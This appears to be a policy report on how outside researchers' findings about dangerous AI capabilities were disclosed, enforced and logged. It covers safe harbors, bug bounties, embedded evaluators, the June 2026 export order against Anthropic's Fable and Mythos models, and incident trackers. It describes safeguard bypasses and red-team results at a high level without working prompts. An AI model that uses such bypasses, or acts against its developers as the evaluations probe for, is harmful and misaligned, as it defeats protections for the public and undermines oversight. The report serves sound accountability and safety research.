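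Outside researchers also risked losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testing involves, including attempts to get around safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and nobody needed an account to test a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 2, which helps explain why so much early research used those two companies' models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research. People who were deterred did no testing, so they are missing from both this evidence and the table above.

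### What bug bounties covered

In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme on the platform Bugcrowd, which paid outsiders $200 to $20,000 for privately reporting security flaws. The programme covered problems such as unauthorised access to other people's accounts and data. It excluded the content of the model's answers, because OpenAI considered safety problems there too diffuse to fix one at a time like ordinary bugs.

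Even reports of conventional security flaws, which the process was built to handle, could stall. The security company Tenable found such a flaw in ChatGPT in December 2024 and asked OpenAI for a contact. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI repeatedly referred the company to its bounty programme, which Tenable said it could not use, and said it could not help in any other way. Another employee then told Tenable that it had the right address after all. Tenable sent its full report on 30 December and asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March, but the timeline shows no reply. This is one company's account of one case.

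The programmes later broadened. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for a general method of defeating its safeguards in areas such as weapons and hacking. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Both offers were for defeating safeguards, so neither would have covered the virology result. Researchers did not have to defeat any safeguard to find that o3 outperformed most virologists.

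Dangerous capabilities fit badly into a process designed for software flaws. OpenAI alone was responsible for the flaw Tenable found in ChatGPT, and could in principle fix it without making ChatGPT worse at anything else. The knowledge measured by the virology test is also useful to people developing vaccines, so removing it would make the model less useful to them, and a filter that hides it from some users has to distinguish them from the rest. It is also unclear when a capability counts as fixed. A bounty programme can close a report once a patch works, but a company that cuts harmful answers from 10 per cent to 2 per cent still has the problem. Several companies' models may have the same capability, so telling one company achieves little. If a model's weights are public, its developer cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

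Standard disclosure deadlines suit downloadable models poorly. In software security, a finder usually keeps the details of a flaw private for about 90 days while the maker prepares a fix. The delay makes sense because users can then install the fix to protect themselves. If a researcher had kept a dangerous ability in Llama 2 private for 90 days, every downloaded copy would still have had it. A delay can still be worthwhile for a hosted model if the company uses the time to build a filter.

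### A safe harbor for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. In the United States, it would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, test only the systems they were allowed to, and avoid harming users or collecting their data. The promise could not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

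The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, and hold them responsible for misuse by the people they approve. A company unwilling to delegate that decision could at least explain suspensions and hear appeals.

Several companies already protected security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because a company should not be the only judge of researchers whose findings embarrass it.

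Companies have reason to be cautious, because their terms exist to deter people with bad intentions and a request for help with a weapon looks the same whoever types it. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection they propose would depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so a criminal would gain nothing from claiming it. That works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway, but less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user during the conversation. They accept that some exemptions might need review in advance, and university checks would help. The University of Zurich's experience on Reddit, where the ethics committee could only advise, suggests that companies would want to know how strict those checks were.

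OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its own safe harbor to research on "model vulnerability" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. The causal link between outside work and a developer's response is clearer here than for almost any finding in the table. The change was also easy to make, since it required rewording a policy rather than altering a product.

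A year later, an overlapping group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes covering much more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. The centre would fill a real gap, since the virology team had to contact the major companies itself and the phishing researchers found similar weaknesses in models from competing developers. But it could not make Google comment or DeepSeek reply, and its detailed records of unfixed problems in many companies' models would need careful protection.

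### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that material and report their conclusions.

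Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The first report under these terms came soon after. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers therefore know that they can't check much of the conclusion, which is better than not being told, but they have to trust METR. Redaction can be lighter. After a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,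 METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic did. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ between assessors, who have described them more fully than most earlier testers described theirs.

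Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the researchers may say so. Mowshowitz quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The right to explain such limits was essential to the agreement, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

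Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December for an embedded assessment at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves which Transluce staff are embedded and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

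OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise.

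Funding is another weak point. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Transluce is taking only computing and equipment from OpenAI. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

These arrangements mostly address a different danger from the 2023–2025 findings, which were about what the public could do with a model already on sale. OpenAI's first assessments concern whether models act against their developer's wishes during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch this. Anthropic does count SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, among its evaluators,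 so biological risk is not left out. A graduate student or other researcher who is not embedded at either company will still need the older channels to report an alarming capability.

Limited access may restrict even evaluators on the inside more than redaction does. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's models could act against their users, outside researchers told EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The dispute is public, unlike OpenAI's dealings with most of the earlier finders.

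## Whether governments treated any finding as an emergency

No government is known to have ordered a company to withdraw a model between 2023 and 2025 because outside researchers had found a dangerous capability in it. Officials restricted DeepSeek, starting within days of R1's release, but they cited personal data and state security. The first emergency order against specific models came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's.

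### Restrictions on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and barred the company from processing Italian users' data. Other authorities soon acted too.

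| Authority | Date in 2025 | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek | Security and ethical concerns about its origin and use |
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January | Barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | Privacy law |
| Texas | 31 January | Banned the app from state devices | Data collection and Chinese government influence |
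| Taiwan | 31 January | Told government agencies not to use it | Data leaks and information security |
| Australia | 4 February | Banned it from federal government devices | Security risk to government systems |
| New York State | 10 February | Banned it from state devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | Paused new downloads until late April | Privacy law |
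| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June | Reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | Transfers of users' data to China |

None of these grounds concerns what R1 could help a user do to other people. Even the Navy's wording, which is the broadest, refers to where the model came from and how people used it. The measures also fit the stated grounds much better than they would fit a concern about misuse. A ban on government devices stops officials from typing confidential material into a Chinese company's app, but it doesn't stop anyone else from downloading the weights and misusing them.

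Timing partly explains this, since six of the eight measures came within about three weeks of R1's release, when little evidence about its knowledge of weapons had been published. Clark told a House committee in June 2025 about R1-0528's results on pandemic pathogens and biological weapons, and Harris's claim about Llama 2 had reached senators in 2023. No emergency measure is known to have followed either. In R1's case there was a good reason, since Clark himself saw no materially new risk in the models. CAISI's evaluation in September led to a public warning from the Commerce Secretary but no order.

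From 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California also passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it did not take effect until 1 January 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its cyber safeguards.

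*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

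The next day, a Friday, the government told Anthropic to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

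Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order was poorly suited to Amazon's finding, because a way around safeguards works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order would have left free to use Fable 5. The order led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

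### Two accounts of the same day

Administration officials say they acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei had declined (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

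People close to Anthropic say the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. They say the Friday call gave it 90 minutes to remove the models and no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the reported bypass as narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The statement does not say whether Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

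On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had not only identified a flaw but also written code showing how to exploit it, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, what Amazon found gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, even with Fable 5 switched off. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result.

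Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her, and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. About 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

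The strongest public evidence for the government's concern came from the UK AI Security Institute. On the day of the release, the institute's Xander Davies wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers from Fable 5. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a complete universal bypass. It is unclear whether US officials relied on the British result, but the result suggests that Fable 5's safeguards had weaknesses beyond the one in Amazon's report.

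An older dispute concerned who could use Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials suspected a South Korean telecommunications company. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company (Fortune (2026)). The bypass may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

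### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after going offline.

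In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems itself, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and sends blocked requests to a weaker model. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become more restrictive in basic biology as well as coding, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

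Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

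The first question is close to a measure of uplift. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score near zero on it. R1's answers about biological weapons could not be scored without a type of comparison that nobody published. The scale is also designed for bypasses of a model's safeguards, so it has no obvious place for a model that gives dangerous help when someone simply asks.

### What later scrutiny found

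No official assessment of the bypass seems to have appeared. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would considerably weaken the case for the order, since the old safeguards were in use on 12 June. But this is Anthropic's summary, published on the day the government lifted the controls, and CAISI does not seem to have released the tests.

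At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Lutnick's letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick, unless officials had started it before the call.

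The order's legal basis also looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in particular countries but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers but never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The department could argue that a rival might extract the technology by training its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument is unpersuasive because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

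### Why this finding led to an order

Amazon's finding was arguably less alarming than several earlier ones. It produced help that weaker models also gave, whereas o3 had outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the same test. Officials took Amazon's finding more seriously because of the capabilities they thought the safeguards were blocking. The preview version of Mythos was far better at hacking than GPT-4 had been in 2024, and Anthropic had called such models too dangerous to release without protection. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. On that view, even a narrow bypass matters because a later one might expose much more dangerous capabilities.

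The government's order could also take effect almost at once. Anthropic ran both models on hosted services and switched them off less than five hours after receiving the letter. No order could have switched off the downloaded copies of R1. But most of the other models in the 2023–2025 tests were hosted too, so hosting made an order possible but did not make one likely.

The law had not changed much either. Lutnick used a power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that had existed throughout the earlier period, though an expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used it before. Officials had become more willing to use it. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, and The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon, which made the finding, was also unusually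 well connected. Its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary on the same day, whereas the virology team had written to the companies and then published.

Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute probably made both sides trust each other less, but it cannot fully explain the order, because the government also required OpenAI to let it examine the GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July.

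An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June made such early access voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's distribution.

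## Whether incident trackers recorded the findings

Few outside researchers could reach senior officials as easily as Amazon did, but a public record could still bring their findings to the government's attention. Several organisations run incident trackers, databases that record harms, near misses or failures involving AI. At least three of the 2023–2025 cases appear in one. The OECD's tracker lists the GPT-4 hacking study and the virology test, and the AI Incident Database lists the Reddit experiment, the only one of the three that involved people who had not agreed to take part.

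### The AI Incident Database's rules

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, partly inspired by the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Human editors decide what to include. In the database, an incident is an event, and a report is a source that describes it, such as a news article. By September 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

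Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played an important part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. An issue is a possible harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. To count as an incident, a case has to pass five tests:

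- A specific event took place.
- The source establishes that an AI system was involved, even if the exact model is unknown.
- The system helped cause the harm.
- Someone or something suffered harm, or came credibly close to it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

The Reddit experiment meets all five criteria. The GPT-4 hacking study fails the fourth, because the agents attacked copies of software in a closed environment. The guide normally excludes such proof-of-concept demonstrations from incidents, and it classifies a paper about a theoretical attack on a type of model as an issue. The tests of R1's answers about biological weapons don't meet all the criteria either, because nobody used the answers. The Reuters phishing test is harder to classify, because some older people did click on the links, but they had volunteered and lost nothing.

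Under these rules, an event is a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's filter blocking a dangerous answer would not normally count either.

The exclusions also don't fit dangerous capabilities well. One of them covers benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing. o3's result on the virology test caused concern because the model scored too well, and the guide has no specific rule for that. The closest category is an issue, which editors can enter as a report without creating an incident.

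The database appears to hold at least one finding as a report with no linked incident. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it expected to cooperate with clearly harmful requests, including some about weapons and drugs, according to The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025). The tests ran without the extra filters that apply in public use. The database holds the article as Report 6186 and shows no incident linked to it, but it links 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) to an incident.

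The editors have not always been this strict. Incident 1188, in the AI Incident Database's *DeepSeek* listing, comes from a report by the think tank American Security Project, which found that several chatbots sometimes gave answers in line with Chinese Communist Party propaganda. This was also an outside test, and it is hard to say who was harmed. Incident 1026, in the database's *DeepSeek AI* listing, has a single report, from a Substack user who said that several models had endorsed suicide during a conversation about mental health. One of the database's older classification schemes includes a question about whether an incident was a test or demonstration in controlled conditions.

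Incident 1188 is dated 25 June 2025, the day Jack Clark gave Congress Anthropic's figures on R1 and biological weapons. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no incident for those figures. Under the current guide, from October 2026, studies of a general pattern belong among the issues, so editors might classify Incident 1188 differently today.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects and classifies entries from news sources around the world, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1043*. It covers hazards as well as incidents, so a laboratory finding can qualify even if it harmed no one. But because the monitor relies on press coverage, it is likely to miss technical papers that no journalist writes about.

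The OECD's incident monitor has entries for both the hacking study and the virology test. *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) is dated 17 April 2024, and *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) is dated 22 April 2025. Under the OECD's definitions, both would be hazards at most, and according to the monitor's explanation of the virology entry, there was no direct harm. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so neither is a judgement by governments that the finding was dangerous.

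The hacking entry also shows how automatic logging can overstate a finding. Its AI-written summary gives the 87 per cent success rate and says that no other model or traditional tool matched GPT-4, but omits that the test covered only 15 flaws. The summary correctly says that GPT-4 worked from public advisories, but the explanation below it wrongly calls these public flaws "zero-day". The entry is dated four days before Rohlf published his critique of the study.

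### AVID and two other trackers

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, has the rules most favourable to laboratory findings. AVID collects failures of general-purpose AI systems, and each report describes one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence. It requires no victim. It sorts reports into four types, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

| Type | Evidence |
|---|---|
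| Issue | Qualitative, from one example or a handful |
| Advisory | Qualitative, from several incidents |
| Measurement | Quantitative, with data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test |

"Issue" has a different meaning here from the one in the AI Incident Database, where it refers to harm that has not yet happened.

As of 23 March 2026, AVID's list included none of the outside studies, though most of the 2023–2025 findings would fit one of AVID's types. The MIT classroom exercise would be an Issue or an Advisory, since the students reported what they found without measuring it. The GPT-4 hacking study and the virology test would be Measurements, and the virology test could be a Detection if AVID used the experts' average score as the threshold.

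AIAAIC and MITRE run two other trackers. AIAAIC's name stands for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, so it might accept a laboratory finding that caused a public controversy. MITRE, the US nonprofit behind the CVE catalogue, runs a scheme for sharing information about AI incidents. It is unconfirmed whether either accepts a finding without a victim, or who selects its entries.

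### What the searches found

In the table below, "not found" means that web searches on 6 December 2026 found no record or, for AVID, that its list of 23 March 2026 contained none. A web search can miss a record that the tracker's own search would find. "Not searched" means that the tracker may or may not have a record.

| Case | Tracker | Record | Date on record | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
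| GPT-4 hacking agents | OECD monitor | Unnumbered entry | 17 April 2024 | Listed among incidents and hazards |
| GPT-4 hacking agents | AI Incident Database | Not found, 6 December 2026 | – | – |
| Virology test | OECD monitor | Unnumbered entry | 22 April 2025 | Listed among incidents and hazards |
| Reddit experiment | AI Incident Database | Incident 1043 | 26 April 2025 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
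| DeepSeek-R1 and biological weapons | AI Incident Database | Not found, 6 December 2026 | – | – |
| Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | AI Incident Database | Report 6186 | 2025 | No linked incident |
| All the outside studies | AVID | Not found, 23 March 2026 | – | – |
| AVID's own tests of DeepSeek-R1 | AVID | AVID-2025-R0021 to R0025 | 26 May 2025 | Measurement |
| All cases | AIAAIC, MITRE | Not searched | – | – |
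| Every other combination | OECD monitor, AI Incident Database | Not searched | – | – |

Incident 1043, the Reddit entry, records what the researchers did more than what the models could do. It is dated the day the forum's moderators announced the experiment, about a month after the posting ended. The AI Incident Database lists University of Zurich researchers as the deployer and Reddit users as the people harmed. It lists the developer only as "Large language model developers", although the team's draft named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Someone checking one of those companies' records in the database would therefore probably miss the incident.

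A search that returns no entry is weak evidence that a finding was minor. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database's coverage depends on publicity, language and editors' time, and that prominent companies and spectacular events are probably overrepresented.

### AVID's own tests of DeepSeek-R1

AVID does have records about dangerous knowledge in R1, but they come from tests it ran itself. On 26 May 2025 it added 23 test results for four models, including five for R1. One of the five, AVID-2025-R0023, covers the chemistry part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. AVID (2025) gives R1's accuracy as 60.5 per cent, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 56 to 65 per cent.

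Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. If R1 either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the share it knew was

(0.605 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47.

On that simple assumption, R1 knew the answers to a little under half of the questions. The entry gives no score for human chemists and no threshold for concern, so readers can't tell from it whether 0.605 is alarming. AVID classifies the result as a Measurement, not a Detection, and puts it under "Performance", with physical safety as the subcategory. "Performance" is a strange category for it, because a higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge is more worrying.

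A high score means little by itself, as AVID's results for much smaller models show. AVID (2025) lists scores on the biology part of WMDP of 0.767 for OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o mini and 0.776 for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. These scores can't be ranked against R1's chemistry score, because one subject may be easier than the other. But if a score above 75 per cent on hazardous biology were enough to warrant an alarm, it would have warranted one for two small models that few people considered a biological threat. Ho and Berg (2025) found that AI systems were quickly approaching perfect scores on most of the biology benchmarks they examined, and were well above the human experts.

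AVID used Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, public software that can run the chemistry part with a single command, so testing another model takes little effort. Using the same method each time also helps in comparing models. AVID tested R1 on a copy hosted by the American company Together AI, so the result should not depend on the filter in DeepSeek's own service. One of the five R1 entries covers biology, so by May 2025 Anthropic was no longer the only public source of evidence about R1's knowledge in that area.

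But a test score like this gives less information than a record of someone else's discovery could. A record of the virology test could include who ran it, which models outscored the experts, when the researchers told the companies and what each company did. It could also link to Ho and Berg's criticism and to Active Site's later laboratory trial. AVID-2025-R0023 contains the fact that R1 answered 60.5 per cent of some chemistry questions correctly, but an official would have to look elsewhere for nearly everything needed to interpret that score.

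### Why software vulnerability records list safeguard failures

Security organisations have recorded failures of chatbots' safeguards since at least 2023. That December, the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes software flaws after reporting them to the makers, described how to bypass one of ChatGPT's restrictions on what it would say about pictures. It rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10. According to its advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), OpenAI replied that this type of problem was outside its bug bounty programme and that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The advisory offered no fix and suggested only restricting use of the application.

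On 30 January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and software makers deal with security flaws, published a note about a later finding, a way around the safeguards of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Dave Kuszmar had reported it, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and reproduced the problem. OpenAI thanked him and had mitigated the problem by the time the note came out, according to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025). During some of those weeks, Tenable was waiting for OpenAI to reply about the flaw it had reported directly. An established intermediary may be harder to ignore, but two cases can't show that going through CERT/CC made the difference.

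The ChatGPT problem fits a vulnerability record because OpenAI had set a rule and Kuszmar found a way to break it. Once OpenAI changed its product, CERT/CC could write that the flaw was mitigated.

The same form is hard to fill in for o3's virology score. The model answered difficult questions correctly, as OpenAI built it to do, and broke no rule. The solution field would also be hard to fill in, for the same reasons that capabilities fit badly into bug bounty programmes.

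Vulnerability records also don't measure how capable a model is, though a bypass that is a nuisance in a weak model could be a serious danger in a strong one. CERT/CC's note lists instructions for making weapons or drugs as an example of what someone could obtain, and mentions the mass production of phishing emails and malware, but it reports no test of whether any of these would work. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a severity scale meant to account for a model's capabilities.

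### The case for logging a finding before harm occurs

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, made the main argument for recording risks as well as events. The AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that did not qualify as incidents but still showed where AI might cause harm. The paper proposed adding a second category, called issues. It followed computer security, which distinguishes a flaw in a web server from an event that exposes someone's private data, because the people who run the server should be able to fix the flaw before any data leaks.

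One of their examples is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but its editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. With only one category, they had to stretch the definition of an incident or leave the reports out. They face a similar choice with the biological weapons findings, but waiting for a first confirmed case there would be far more dangerous.

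McGregor and colleagues also thought that a lower category would encourage companies to report problems. In aviation, operators must report accidents, but reporting less serious incidents is mostly voluntary. If governments penalised AI companies for hiding incidents, a company could use the lower category to report a problem early without conceding that it was an incident, and leave the classification until later. This might have appealed to OpenAI, which saw the Illinois group's results before publication and asked the group to withhold the prompts. A public record could have stated the results and OpenAI's response without the prompts.

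An agent breaking into a practice server is more like an inspector finding a crack in an aircraft wing than a near miss between two aircraft. After a near miss, investigators can ask what went wrong and what prevented a crash, but the practice break-in had no intended victim and no harm was narrowly avoided. Inspectors record cracks because other aircraft of the same type may have them. That is also a good reason to log capabilities, especially in open-weight models, where a warning would mainly help other people prepare.

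### The case against

Atherton and McGregor give the clearest reasons for keeping these findings out of the incident list. Readers should be able to learn from an incident entry what happened, to whom and in what setting, and they can't learn that from a test score. Atherton and McGregor caution editors against classifying a risk as an incident just because the subject is important. Mixing the two would also make the database harder to use, because anyone counting incidents that involve chatbots would count laboratory results along with real losses. These reasons support putting the findings in a separate category more than leaving them unrecorded. Sean McGregor helped write both the 2022 proposal and the current guide, and the two are consistent on this point.

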